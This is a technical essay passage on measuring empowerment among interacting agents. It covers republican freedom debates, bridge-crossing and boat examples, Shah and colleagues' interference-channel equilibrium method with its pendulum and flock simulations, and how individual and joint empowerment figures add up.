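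Sen disagreed with the extra condition. Qizilbash reports his reply in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. Sen compares three situations of a disabled woman. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her out of goodwill. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen thinks she is free to go out in both the second and third situations, and that a theory which groups the volunteers with no help misses something important. If the sensor reads whether she goes out, she has 0 bits of empowerment without help and 1 bit with either kind of helper, which matches Sen's view. If the analyst takes the worst case over what helpers may lawfully do, she also has 0 bits with the volunteers, which matches the republican view.

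Qizilbash suggests that Sen's approach could distinguish between the volunteers and the servants if self-respect were among the things that people should be able to achieve, because relying on goodwill can undermine it. Adding self-respect to the sensor doesn't do the same for empowerment. If the woman lacks self-respect whether she goes out or stays in, her empowerment is still 1 bit, because capacity depends only on what varies with her actions. We could distinguish the two cases with a goal-based measure, because "go out and keep my self-respect" would be a goal that she can attain only with the servants.

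*Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* examines another reply, from Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. They hold that a person's present freedom depends on how probable future interference is, so a favour that somebody may withdraw gives less freedom than a secure right, without any need for a separate condition. In the bridge example, a 10 per cent chance that Ben turns hostile lowered Ana's empowerment in this way, to 0.9 or 0.76 bits. But if volunteers and servants each turn up 99 per cent of the time, Carter and Kramer have no reason to rank one above the other, while Pettit does.

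An analyst who shares Pettit's concern can still use the best-response assumption and report how hostile Ben would have to be before Ana lost her influence. Suppose the law imposes a fine worth 3 on anyone who goes out to meet a person already crossing. If Ana goes, going is now worth −4 − w to Ben, so he waits unless w is below −2. He will block her only if he values her loss at more than twice an equal gain of his own. Among the attitudes with a positive weight on his own payoff, the share for which he yields rises from 65 to 85 per cent. If Ben is merely selfish, Ana has 1 bit of empowerment with or without the fine, but the fine makes her empowerment depend much less on his attitude.

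However, somebody has to collect the fine. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) applies his objection about large groups to the citizens who keep a government in check. Lovett and Pettit reject his conclusion in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. They describe the alleged conflict as one between requiring the law to robustly protect individuals and requiring the people, acting as a team, to control the state that makes the law. For Ana, the fine replaces dependence on Ben with dependence on her fellow citizens. This is probably an improvement, because many people would have to turn against her at once, but the figure for a law-abiding Ben doesn't include the risk that they will.

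### When people do not play equilibria

An equilibrium requires people to respond well to each other and to have correct expectations, and experiments cast doubt on both. In the ultimatum game, two people divide a sum of money. The proposer requests a share, and the responder either accepts what is left or refuses, in which case both get only a fixed fallback, often nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept anything above the fallback. Since Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1982, proposers have typically offered 40 to 50 per cent, and many responders have refused offers below about 20 per cent. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) presents a model that relaxes both requirements, and compares data from a later experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues with the perfectly rational choice.

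Refusing money to punish a greedy offer is like Ben going out onto the bridge to punish Ana for pushing ahead. If one in ten people in Ben's position would do that, Ana's empowerment when he moves second is 0.76 bits instead of 1. The analyst could keep the best-response assumption and add a dislike of pushiness to Ben's aims. But if the analyst adjusts Ben's aims after each surprise, the assumption fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing.

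Alternatively, Ben may make mistakes. Suppose he chooses by softmax, as people do in Heitzig and Potham's model, with β = 2 (a higher β means fewer mistakes). When he moves second and Ana goes, he wrongly goes too with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12, and she has 0.73 bits. If both move at once and choose by softmax, with correct expectations about each other's mistakes, the only equilibrium for β up to 2 is the one in which each goes half the time, so the selection problem disappears and each has 0.32 bits. Above 2, the one-sided equilibria return. At β = 5, Ana has 0.97 bits in the one that favours her and Ben has almost none.

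Wrong expectations can produce pairs of empowerment values that no equilibrium allows. If Ana and Ben each expect the other to yield, both go, and both have 0 bits. If each expects the other to push ahead, both wait and both have 1 bit, since either could have crossed by going. Such wrong expectations are most likely between strangers who have no convention to follow. Regular users of the bridge have probably settled into an equilibrium, but then the analyst may be able to get Ben's policy directly from records of their crossings, without knowing his aims. The best-response assumption is most useful when the rules are about to change. The analyst can't use records from before the fine to predict how Ben will act once it applies, but can use his aims, if the analyst has them right.

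## When everyone's influence is tested at the same time

When Ana and Ben pursue ordinary goals, Ben responds to what Ana tends to do, and the probing distribution that the analyst uses to test her influence does not affect him. Shah and colleagues instead test everyone's influence at once, so the tests interfere with one another. Each agent picks the probing distribution that maximises its own empowerment, given the distributions the others have picked. The result is a Nash equilibrium with each agent's empowerment as its payoff, so the analyst does not need to know anyone's goals.

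Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv had earlier studied two interacting agents in a grid world in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). The agents' empowerment depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared, and it was highest at a particular balance between their freedom and the constraints they put on each other. Shah and colleagues' method extends to continuous movement and large groups.

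### One agent's signal is another's noise

The method borrows the interference channel, a model from radio engineering in which several speakers transmit on the same frequency, each to their own listener, and every listener also picks up the other speakers. Here each speaker is an agent choosing actions, and its listener is that agent's own later state, as read by its sensor.

Capacity is very hard to compute for most continuous systems, so Shah and colleagues first linearise the system. They work out what would happen over the next t steps if nobody acted, then calculate how much a small push by each agent at each step would change every agent's state at the end of that period. These sensitivities form a grid of blocks. The block F(n, m) contains the effect of agent m's actions on agent n's state, so F(n, n) contains the effect of agent n's actions on its own state. The linearisation is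 accurate only for pushes so small that doubling the push doubles the effect.

Three further assumptions make the capacity computable: test actions follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a power budget P limits their average squared size, and every sensor has some random error. Without this error, an agent in a continuous world could detect arbitrarily small differences, and its empowerment would be infinite.

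The other agents enter through the noise. Let C(n) be agent n's sensor, written as a matrix that picks out the components of the state it reads. Let S(m) be the covariance matrix of agent m's test actions, which records how much each action varies and which ones vary together. The effective noise in agent n's reading is then

N(n) = sensor noise + Σ_{m≠n} C(n) F(n, m) S(m) F(n, m)ᵀ C(n)ᵀ

Each term in the sum is the variation that one other agent's test causes in agent n's reading. Adding the terms up assumes that the others choose their test actions independently of each other. If G(n) is the variation that agent n causes in its own reading, computed in the same way from F(n, n) and S(n), then

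empowerment of n = ½ log₂ ( |G(n) + N(n)| / |N(n)| )

The bars stand for the determinant, which for a sensor with a single reading is the number itself. Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

Agent n can't change N(n), but it can decide how to spread its power budget over its possible actions. The best method is called water-filling, because it works like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. Each section of the floor is an independent direction in which the agent can act, and the floor is higher where the noise is greater relative to the agent's effect. The water is the agent's power. It settles at one level, and any section above that level stays dry. Suppose an agent has a power of 10 and two directions with an effect of 1 each, and the noise is 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The water level is 8, because (8 − 1) + (8 − 5) = 10, so the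 agent puts 7 into the first direction and 3 into the second. This gives it ½ log₂ 8 + ½ log₂ 1.6 = 1.84 bits, compared with 1.79 for an even split. If the noise in the second direction were 15, the agent would put all its power into the first.

When one agent changes its distribution, the noise for all the others changes, so they have to adjust too. The algorithm starts from arbitrary distributions and goes through the agents one by one, recalculating the noise and water-filling again for each. It stops when a full round changes almost nothing. At that point every distribution is a best response to the others.

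### Two agents with one action each

The simplest case has two agents, each with a single action and a single reading. Say Ana and Ben are steering two boats tied together by a loose rope. Each has a power of 10 and sensor noise of 1. Each boat responds fully to its own rudder and half as much to the other's, which is a cross-gain of 0.5. Since each has only one action, the best response is always to use the whole budget. Ben's test therefore adds 0.5² · 10 = 2.5 to the noise in Ana's reading, and

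Ana's empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + 10/(1 + 2.5)) = 0.97 bits

Ben has the same. Without the rope, each would have ½ log₂(1 + 10) = 1.73 bits.

In this case, 0.97 bits is also Ana's worst case if Ben has the same power limit and can't see her action before he chooses his. If Ben's actions are Gaussian with a power of 10, Ana can't get more than 0.97 bits, because a Gaussian signal is the best one against Gaussian noise. If Ana's test actions are Gaussian with a power of 10, Ben can't push her below 0.97 bits, because Gaussian noise does the most damage of any noise with the same power. Ana and Ben reached the same kind of balance on the bridge when they both tossed a coin. At this equilibrium, the actions that test Ben's influence most thoroughly are also the ones that interfere most with Ana's, even though he isn't trying to harm anyone.

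The equilibrium and worst-case figures can differ as soon as people have several actions. Suppose Ben has two levers, one that moves only his own boat and one that moves only Ana's, with a gain of 0.5. A hostile Ben would put all his power into the second lever, leaving Ana with 0.97 bits. If Ben maximises his own empowerment instead, he puts all his power into the first lever, because the second doesn't move his boat. Ana then has 1.73 bits. The equilibrium figure counts only the interference that others cause while testing their influence over their own outcomes. It can't be lower than the worst case under the same power limits, and it can be much higher.

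Ben's power limit affects Ana's figure even if he never uses the extra power. If he gets an engine that raises his limit to 100 but steers as before, Ana's figure drops from 0.97 to ½ log₂(1 + 10/26) = 0.23 bits. Pettit and other republicans would probably approve of this result. However, Ben's extra power lowers Ana's figure only to the extent that the actions that serve his own influence also affect her boat. The second lever only gives him power to interfere, so it doesn't change the equilibrium figure.

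### When there is only one equilibrium

If the algorithm could reach different equilibria from different starting points, an agent's empowerment would depend on the analyst's choice of starting point. To rule this out, Shah and colleagues rely on sufficient conditions from Wang's (2025) article on wireless networks, *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*. The central condition is that a round of best responses must be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated rounds then lead to the same point wherever they begin.

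This condition is sound but hard to check directly, so Wang proposes a test that uses a table of interference strengths. Each entry is the interference from one user divided by the total noise and interference at the receiver. The entries in a row therefore add up to less than 1 however strong the interference is, so every case passes the test. That is harmless with a single frequency, where everybody uses full power and there is only one equilibrium. With several frequencies, the test would also pass cases that have more than one equilibrium.

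Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2008) give a stricter test in *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm*. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that it is unique if the spectral radius of their interference matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. With one action and one reading each, the matrix entries are the squared cross-gains divided by the squared direct gains. In the boat example, both entries are 0.25, and so is the spectral radius. Under this condition, the iteration converges even if some users update rarely or use outdated information. A user whose receiver has more dimensions than its transmitter can reach needs a stricter condition, which also depends on power and noise. In terms of empowerment, this is an agent that senses more than it can steer.

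Beyond the limit, there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, if each boat has two independent directions, say sideways and forwards, and the cross-gain within each direction is 2, the entries are 4 and there are at least three equilibria. In one, Ana uses only the first direction and Ben only the second, and each has 1.73 bits, with no interference from the other. In another, they swap directions. In a third, both spread their power evenly, and each has log₂(1 + 5/21) = 0.31 bits. The one-sided equilibria exist only if the squared cross-gain is at least 1, which is where the guarantee of Scutari and colleagues stops applying.

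The order of updates also matters. If Ana and Ben both start in the first direction and update at the same moment, both move to the second, then both move back, and so on forever. If they update one after the other, as in the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, Ana moves to the second direction and Ben stays in the first. Even a unique equilibrium need not be stable, according to *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (2009), a tutorial on the same game.

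### The bridge again

The same idea works without Gaussian distributions if the analyst uses the exact capacity formula for the bridge. With the own-outcome sensor, Ana's best probing distribution depends on the probability p that Ben goes. As derived for a fixed policy, her probability y of getting across should satisfy log₂((1 − y)/y) = h(p)/(1 − p), so she should go with probability q = y/(1 − p).

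Suppose Ben starts by tossing a coin. Ana's best response is to go with probability 0.40. Ben's best response to that is 0.41, and after that the two-decimal figure no longer changes. At the fixed point q equals p, so

log₂((1 − p + p²)/(p − p²)) = h(p)/(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.41. Each person's empowerment is log₂(1 + 2^(−1.65)) ≈ 0.40 bits. Almost every other starting point leads to the same place. If Ben never goes at first, Ana's best probability is 0.5, his reply to that is 0.40, and hers is then 0.41. The exception is a Ben who always goes. Ana then has 0 bits whatever she does, so no probability is best for her, and if she happens to pick always going too, both are stuck at 0 bits.

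The game of Chicken had three equilibria on the same bridge. Here there is one, apart from that deadlock, because no one gains empowerment by always going. Someone who always goes may get across more often, but their test actions carry no information. This is also why the 0.40 bits is well above Ana's worst case of 0, in which Ben always goes. With the full-state sensor, both people toss a coin at equilibrium and get 0.5 bits each, which equals the worst case when both move at once.

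### Two pendulums and a flock

Shah and colleagues ran two simulations in which agents act to increase empowerment. An egoistic agent increases its own empowerment, and an altruistic agent increases the empowerment of another agent the experimenter picked.

In the first simulation, two agents each control a pendulum by applying torque at its hinge, and an elastic tendon connects the tips. Each agent senses only its own angle, and its empowerment covers the next 1.3 seconds in steps of a hundredth of a second. A pendulum counts as "up" if it is within one radian, about 57 degrees, of vertical. Upright positions are attractive because a pendulum near the top is unstable, so that a small torque makes a large difference to where it ends up. The simulations covered many combinations of maximum torque for the two agents:

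- If one egoistic agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up and stay there, and held the weaker one down through the tendon.
- If the agents were about equally strong, both could end up upright. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent has.
- Neither agent got upright with a torque limit below about 0.5, in the units of the simulation.
- If the right agent was altruistic towards the left one, the left agent got upright at many more torque settings, including some at which it could not have done so under egoistic control. The stronger the helper, the less torque the left agent needed.

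Neither agent has a preference for dominance or cooperation, so these outcomes come from the mechanics of the tendon and the torque limits. The word "empowerment" can therefore mislead, because a stronger agent that acts only to keep its own options open can hold another one down without intending to.

The second simulation is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed in two dimensions, based on a standard model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues. Each agent tends to turn towards the direction its neighbours are heading. Shah and colleagues added a control that lets each agent accelerate its own turning, and each agent senses only its own heading.

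Without egoistic control, the flock aligned quickly. The order parameter, which is 1 if everybody heads the same way and 0 if the headings cancel out, approached 1, and average empowerment fell steadily. With egoistic control, average empowerment stayed much higher throughout and the order parameter stayed near 0. Snapshots on the project page show random headings after 1 second, but by 200 seconds they show a band in which two streams move in opposite directions, so the headings cancel out without being random. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 of them acted to raise the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock, who aligned with each other.

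Agents in the flock hardly affect distant agents. In three random states, the average influence between agents was about 700 times weaker in the second-nearest of four distance bands than in the nearest. The calculation can therefore leave out most blocks of the grid, which keeps it manageable for large groups.

Both simulations test the equilibrium step only lightly, because each agent senses a single angle. The noise in its reading is then one number, and whatever that number is, the agent's best sequence of pushes is the one that changes its angle most. No agent's best response depends on what the others do, so the algorithm finds the only equilibrium in one round, however strong the coupling. Interference still lowers the empowerment values, but no agent adjusts to it. Agents that sensed both their angle and their speed would have a real choice about where to put their power.

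It is also unclear how much the interference affects the patterns. Shah and colleagues compare the egoistic flock with an uncontrolled one, but not with a flock in which every agent computes its empowerment as if the others did nothing. If that flock also split into two streams, the streams would come from maximising empowerment rather than from how the method treats other agents.

### Evaluating with one assumption, acting on another

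Each state's empowerment is calculated as if everyone tests their influence at full power. When an agent chooses its next action, however, the formulas of Shah and colleagues set all other agents' actions to zero for that step. Agent n looks for the action that leads to the next state with the highest empowerment. In practice, it follows the gradient of its empowerment in the current state.

The two assumptions can conflict. Suppose there is a second one-lane bridge next to the first. Ana and Ben have 0.40 bits each at a shared bridge, and a person alone at a bridge has 1 bit. Each assumes that the other will stay, so both walk to the second bridge, where they again have 0.40 bits. Then both walk back. The mistake is probably small in the pendulum simulation, since each agent sees the result of the other's move a hundredth of a second later. It would matter more for people who commit to a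 decision for a day or a year.

In the altruistic runs, the helper chooses its actions to raise the left agent's empowerment. But that empowerment is still computed as though the helper were testing its own influence at full power, so the helper is treated as a source of noise. Using the helper's actual policy instead would often give a higher figure.

### Do people behave like noise?

When the analyst tests one person at a time, it doesn't matter that nobody behaves like the probing distribution. In Shah and colleagues' method, Ben's probing distribution is also the noise in Ana's channel, so her computed empowerment is accurate only if he behaves as the distribution describes, or at least disturbs her as much. Even the simulated agents don't do this, because they follow the gradient of their empowerment instead of acting randomly.

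In the bridge example, this assumption amounts to predicting that Ben goes at random 41 per cent of the time, regardless of what he wants. Ana's empowerment is then 0.40 bits, but it would be 0 if Ben always went and 1 bit if he always waited. A good forecast of his behaviour would give a more accurate figure in both cases. The equilibrium is more useful when no forecast exists, for example for machines that nobody has yet deployed. It also doesn't depend on how finely the analyst divides Ben's actions, unlike the assumption that he picks among his listed actions at random.

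People also don't choose independently. Suppose ten others affect Ana's boat, each with a cross-gain of 0.5 and a power of 10. If they act independently, they add 25 to her noise, and her empowerment is 0.23 bits. If they all copy one leader, their pushes add up before the squaring, so the extra noise is (10 · 0.5)² · 10 = 250, and her empowerment is 0.03 bits. Agents in the flock do take their direction from their neighbours, but in the model that tendency is part of the dynamics, not the test actions.

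People can also do better than the equilibrium by taking turns. If Ana and Ben act on alternate occasions, each with twice the power, their average power is unchanged and each gets ½ · ½ log₂(1 + 20) = 1.10 bits, compared with 0.97 when both act all the time. *A New Outer Bound and the Noisy-Interference Sum-Rate Capacity* (2007) shows that, for two equally placed users, treating the other as noise beats taking turns only if the squared cross-gain is at most (√(1 + 2P) − 1)/(2P). That limit is 0.18 for a power of 10, and the squared cross-gain here is 0.25. But taking turns isn't an equilibrium. If Ben acts only on his own occasions, Ana can get 1.23 bits by spreading her power over all the occasions, and if both do this they are back at 0.97. The same is true of the bridge, where alternating priority gives each person an average of 0.5 bits, against 0.40 at the fixed point, but only if they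 keep to the arrangement.

The method also assumes that whoever reads Ana's outcome treats Ben's influence as meaningless noise. Etkin, Tse and Wang (2008), in *Gaussian Interference Channel Capacity to Within One Bit*, point out that interference carries information and has structure that a receiver can use. They find five regimes for two equally placed users when signals are much stronger than the noise. Treating interference as noise is optimal, within their approximation, only in the weakest regime, where the interference measured in decibels is less than half as strong as the signal. In the intermediate regimes, it is better to decode part of the interference and subtract it. If the interference is stronger than the signal, it is better to decode all of it, and if it is more than twice as strong in decibels, it does no harm. As interference grows, the best figure that both users can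 reach falls, recovers, falls again and then rises to the level it would have without interference. These results are accurate to within one bit, so they are too coarse to rank options as close as 0.97 and 1.10.

With a cross-gain of 4, Ben's actions add 160 to the noise in Ana's reading, and the equilibrium figure is ½ log₂(1 + 10/161) = 0.04 bits. But if Ana and Ben each choose among long sequences of actions from a list that the observer knows, Ben's influence is strong enough for the observer to tell which sequence he picked, subtract its effect, and read Ana's sequence as if she were alone. Ana's figure is then 1.73 bits per action.

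Which of the two figures measures Ana's power depends on what one wants to know. The higher figure reflects the fact that an observer who watches her boat and knows Ben's list can work out nearly everything she did with her rudder. But the boat still goes mostly where Ben steers it, because his rudder moves it four times as far as hers does, so 0.04 bits is closer to what most people mean by influence over one's own position. If Ana can learn Ben's sequence early enough to plan around it, though, the higher figure also reflects her ability to choose actions that offset his, as far as her power allows.

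## Adding information-based figures

A planner who compares two designs for a crossing wants a figure for everybody who uses it, and so does a machine that serves several people. The obvious candidate is the sum of the individual empowerments. One way to tell whether that sum means anything is to compare it with joint empowerment, for which the analyst treats the group as a single agent that chooses all its members' actions:

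joint empowerment = max over p(a, b) of I(A, B; S)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on pairs of actions, including those in which Ana's and Ben's choices are correlated. In a world without chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of results the group can bring about. Ana and Ben can bring about three results on the bridge, so their joint empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

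### People who do not affect each other

Suppose Ana and Ben each have their own bridge. Ana's outcome X depends only on her action a and chance, Ben's outcome Y depends only on his action b and chance, and the chance events on the two bridges are independent. Then p(x, y | a, b) = p(x | a) · p(y | b). Ana's outcome probabilities don't depend on Ben's action, so her empowerment is the same whether he keeps to a fixed policy, resists her or pursues his own goals.

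However the two behave,

I(A, B; X, Y) = H(X, Y) − H(X, Y | A, B)
= H(X, Y) − H(X | A) − H(Y | B)
≤ H(X) + H(Y) − H(X | A) − H(Y | B)
= I(A; X) + I(B; Y)

The second line follows from the separation of the two tables. The third holds because the joint uncertainty of two outcomes is never greater than the sum of their separate uncertainties. The last line is at most the sum of the two empowerments, so joint empowerment can't exceed that sum. Joint empowerment reaches the sum when each person independently uses their own best probing distribution, because X and Y are then independent and the inequality becomes an equality. The sum therefore equals joint empowerment under every assumption about the other person.

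The condition about chance matters even when people can't affect each other's outcomes. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a switch and a lamp, and one coin toss decides whether the wiring of both is reversed. Neither can touch the other's lamp. Nobody can learn anything about Ana's switch from her lamp alone, or about Ben's from his, so their figures add up to 0 bits. But the lamps agree exactly when the switches agree, so somebody who sees both lamps learns 1 bit about what the two people did.

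### One outcome that everybody affects

On the shared bridge, the tables are not separate. If the outcome for both people is the full state S and they choose independently, the analyst can average over Ben's action, which gives Ana I(A; S), or treat it as known, which gives her I(A; S | B). The second option assumes that whoever reads the outcome knows Ben's action, but Ana need not know it.

The chain rule of information theory splits the joint information into two steps:

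I(A, B; S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S | A)

The second term is at least as large as I(B; S), because

I(B; S | A) = H(B) − H(B | S, A) ≥ H(B) − H(B | S) = I(B; S)

The first equality uses the independence of the two choices, and the inequality holds because extra knowledge can't raise average uncertainty. The same is true with the names exchanged, so

I(A; S) + I(B; S) ≤ I(A, B; S) ≤ I(A; S | B) + I(B; S | A)

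If Ana and Ben each choose their action on the bridge with even odds, nobody gets across half the time, and each of them gets across a quarter of the time. The entropy of the state is 1.5 bits, and since the two actions determine the state, the joint information is also 1.5 bits. As before, each person's figure is 0.5 bits with the other averaged out and 1 bit with the other's action known. The two people's figures therefore add up to 1 bit in the first case and 2 bits in the second, compared with 1.5 bits of joint information.

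The joint information lies halfway between the two sums, as it does for any two people who act independently. Both gaps equal I(A; B | S), the amount that one person's action reveals about the other's once the outcome is known. When nobody gets across, the two actions must have been the same, so knowing one reveals the other. This happens half the time and reveals 1 bit each time, so each gap is half a bit.

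The totals differ more for a staircase light with a switch at each end. If Ana and Ben each toss a coin to decide whether to flip their switch, the light gives no information about either choice on its own, but it reveals each person's choice to anyone who knows the other's. The two people's figures add up to 0 bits if neither is computed with the other's choice known, 1 bit if only one is, and 2 bits if both are. The light has only two states, so it can't hold 2 bits, and 0 bits is also a poor description because Ana and Ben together control it completely.

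The inequality also holds for larger groups, because each person's term in the chain rule lies between their figure with everybody else averaged out and their figure with everybody else known. The joint information need not lie halfway between the two sums. In the committee of five, each member's two figures are about 0.10 and 0.375 bits when the others vote at random, so the sums are about 0.52 and 1.875 bits, while the joint information is 1 bit.

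### Splitting the total

The chain rule is the only general method for making individual figures add up exactly. Each person's figure treats the actions of people already counted as known and everyone else's as unknown. If Ana is counted first, she gets 0.5 bits and Ben gets 1 bit, for a total of 1.5. If Ben is counted first, he gets 0.5 bits and Ana gets 1. Because the bridge is symmetrical, there is no reason to prefer either order, and averaging the two gives each person 0.75 bits. With more people, the analyst averages over every order in which they could be added. This average is known in game theory as the Shapley value. The committee is also symmetrical, so each member gets 0.2 bits.

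Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, set this problem up as a multiple-access channel, in which several senders share one receiver. Shah and colleagues instead give each agent its own receiver. The choice between the two channels is the choice between the full-state and the own-outcome sensor. For a multiple-access channel, information theory gives the pairs of rates at which two senders can transmit at the same time:

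- Ana's rate is at most I(A; S | B).
- Ben's rate is at most I(B; S | A).
- The two rates add up to at most I(A, B; S).

With coin tosses on the bridge, each rate can be at most 1 bit and their sum at most 1.5 bits. The two staggered splits are the corners of this region, and 0.75 bits each is midway between them. A rate of 1 bit each is outside the region.

The staggered figures are therefore achievable. Over many crossings, an observer who knows which sequences Ana and Ben might be using can first work out Ana's sequence at 0.5 bits a crossing, treating Ben's as noise, and then use it to read Ben's at 1 bit. But the region describes what this observer can decode, and Capdepuy and colleagues point out that an agent can't know what the other does at the same moment unless both draw on some common source.

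The split also depends on how people behave. If Ben goes nine times out of ten and Ana decides by coin toss, the joint information is 1.23 bits, and averaging over both orders gives Ana 0.88 and Ben 0.35. Ben's share has shrunk only because his actions vary less, since he has the same options as before. The method divides up the influence people exert, so someone with a settled habit gets little credit for what they could have done.

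*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates trained agents by dividing a joint move into intermediate states and crediting each agent with how much its action makes the other agents' decisions more certain. This credit is written as a sum of mutual informations, one for each other agent. Like the other sums, it counts the influence on a decision twice if two agents always decide alike.

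### What coordination adds

If Ana and Ben may coordinate, they can exceed 1.5 bits by making the three results equally likely. To do this, they choose the same action a third of the time, split evenly between both going and both waiting. Their joint empowerment is 1.585 bits, which they can reach only if their choices are correlated.

Capdepuy and colleagues study this difference with two agents that start from a fixed position, act once at the same time, and both perceive the whole resulting state. They call the capacity with independent actions the total capacity and the capacity with correlated actions the joint capacity. One of their examples is the bridge with one person's actions renamed, where the total capacity is 1.5 bits and the joint capacity is 1.585 bits. They measure coordination by I(A; B), the mutual information between the two agents' actions, and reaching the joint capacity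 in this example requires 0.082 bits.

The gain of 0.085 bits is slightly larger than the coordination that produces it. To see how common this is, they computed both capacities for a grid of about 1.5 million channels with two actions per agent and four possible results. In most of these, the gain was no larger than the coordination. They don't know why it is larger in a few channels, but suggest that the shared information may somehow count twice.

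Coordination did not more than double the capacity in any of the channels, though Capdepuy and colleagues have only numerical evidence for such a limit. One of their examples reaches it, and can be described as a lamp controlled by two people, each with a red and a green button. If both press the same colour, the lamp shows it, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides the colour. When they choose independently, the best they can do is press at random. The lamp's colour then has an entropy of 1 bit, but on average half a bit of uncertainty remains once both choices are known, so the capacity is 0.5 bits. If they always agree, the capacity is 1 bit.

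Coordination needs a source C, such as a plan or a signal that both people see. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that the information the two actions carry beyond what C contains can't exceed the total capacity. The two choices are independent given any value of C, so the earlier limit holds for each value and therefore for the average. On the bridge, at most 1.5 of the 1.585 bits can come from choices that Ana and Ben make for themselves, and at least 0.085 must be information about the signal. The signal's share can be as high as all 1.585 bits, as when Ana and Ben obey a traffic controller who picks one of the three results at random and decide nothing themselves. Joint empowerment is the same in both cases, because it measures what a group could do as one agent, regardless of who decides.

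The effect was small in the one spatial example that Capdepuy and colleagues worked out. In it, two agents stand on a row of tiles, move at the same time and can't share a tile.

| Possible moves | Distance | Independent actions | Coordinated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | any | 2 | 2 |
| Left, right, stay | adjacent | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| Left, right, stay | one tile between | 2.92 | 3 |
| Left, right, stay | two tiles between | 3.17 | 3.17 |

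If adjacent agents can only move left or right, they can still block each other, but coordination adds nothing. Each of the four pairs of moves leads to a different arrangement, so both attempted moves can be worked out from the state, and all three totals in the inequality are 2 bits. People's figures can therefore add even when they get in each other's way, provided every choice can be worked out from the shared state. If the agents can also stay put, several pairs of moves leave adjacent agents where they were. The nine pairs then lead to only six arrangements, so joint empowerment is at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

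Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that maximise such quantities to start coordinating spontaneously. They infer this from the capacities, since their agents don't learn or choose anything. The incentive also looks weak, at 0.08 bits. They caution that the results may not hold for agents that see only part of the state, for environments with memory or for more than two agents.

Their 2007 paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, had already measured individual agents' empowerment in simulations. In the first, two rigid L-shaped agents moved one tile at a time on an 8 by 8 grid with wrapped edges. Each sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's, with noise in every bit. Each extra bit of shared position raised their empowerment when they were large enough to collide, but made no difference when they couldn't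 collide.

This result is partly due to the measure, which pools all starting positions. After a move from an unknown place, an agent is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid, so an agent on its own would score zero. The later readings depended on the move only because of collisions, and every figure stayed below 0.02 bits.

The second simulation put many agents on a larger grid and let them move at random. Each sensed only how crowded its surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at a medium density, because an agent in empty space had nothing to sense and one in a crowd couldn't move. In the third simulation, 1,000 agents moved towards the sensor readings that had so far gone with high empowerment. They formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a membrane-like ring of agents. Empowerment rose sharply while some of these structures formed, but none lasted. Other agents were a source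 of noise, but they were also all there was to influence and perceive. The sum of people's empowerment can therefore grow when they move closer together, which the bridge example doesn't show.

### When each figure assumes that the other gives way

With own-outcome sensors, the sum on the bridge depends entirely on the assumptions behind the two figures. In bits:

| What each figure assumes | Ana | Ben | Sum |
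|---|---|---|---|
| The other waits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The other moves second and yields | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The equilibrium in which Ana goes and Ben waits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both test their influence at once | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The other tosses a coin | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| The other resists | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two people's own outcomes together determine the full state, because the full-state sensor records only who is across. Joint empowerment is therefore 1.585 bits in every row, and the first two sums exceed it. Two bits would require four distinguishable results, but the bridge allows only three, because Ana and Ben can't both get across. Adding their figures treats that fourth result as possible. Each figure is correct by itself, but each is computed with the other person waiting or yielding.

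This can happen even in equilibrium. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben wants to cross. Both wait, neither would gain by crossing, and each has 1 bit of empowerment because each could have crossed.

The error grows with the number of people. In Cohen's locked room, where at most one of ten people can leave, each person has 1 bit of empowerment as long as the others stay put, and the sum is 10 bits. But the group can bring about only eleven results, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, so its joint empowerment is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. In the second room, where everybody can leave, the sum and the joint empowerment are both 10 bits, so the sum doesn't distinguish the two rooms.

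An overcount is impossible if a single pattern of independent behaviour underlies all the figures. Ana's own outcome is part of the state, so it can't tell us more about her action than the state does, and

I(A; X) + I(B; Y) ≤ I(A; S) + I(B; S) ≤ I(A, B; S)

This covers Shah and colleagues' method, in which everybody tests at once, and worst-case figures when people move at the same time. Ana can spread her actions in a way that guarantees her figure whatever Ben does, and Ben can likewise guarantee his. If both do this, each gets at least the guaranteed amount, and the two amounts together can't exceed the joint information. The argument fails if the person being measured sees the other's move first. With the full-state sensor, Ana and Ben then have 1 bit each in the worst case, again a total of 2 bits.

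A sum that is safe in this sense may still be far too low. In the example of the two boats joined by a rope, each person has 0.97 bits at the equilibrium, or 1.94 together. The joint information for the same test actions is

½ log₂ |I + 10 · H · Hᵀ| = ½ log₂(13.5² − 10²) = 3.18 bits

where I is the identity matrix and H is the table of gains, 1 for a person's own boat and 0.5 for the other's. Coordination would raise this only to 3.20. The sum is lower because each figure treats the other rudder's pull as noise, whereas somebody who watches both boats can largely work out what both people did.

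### Joint empowerment as a limit for each member

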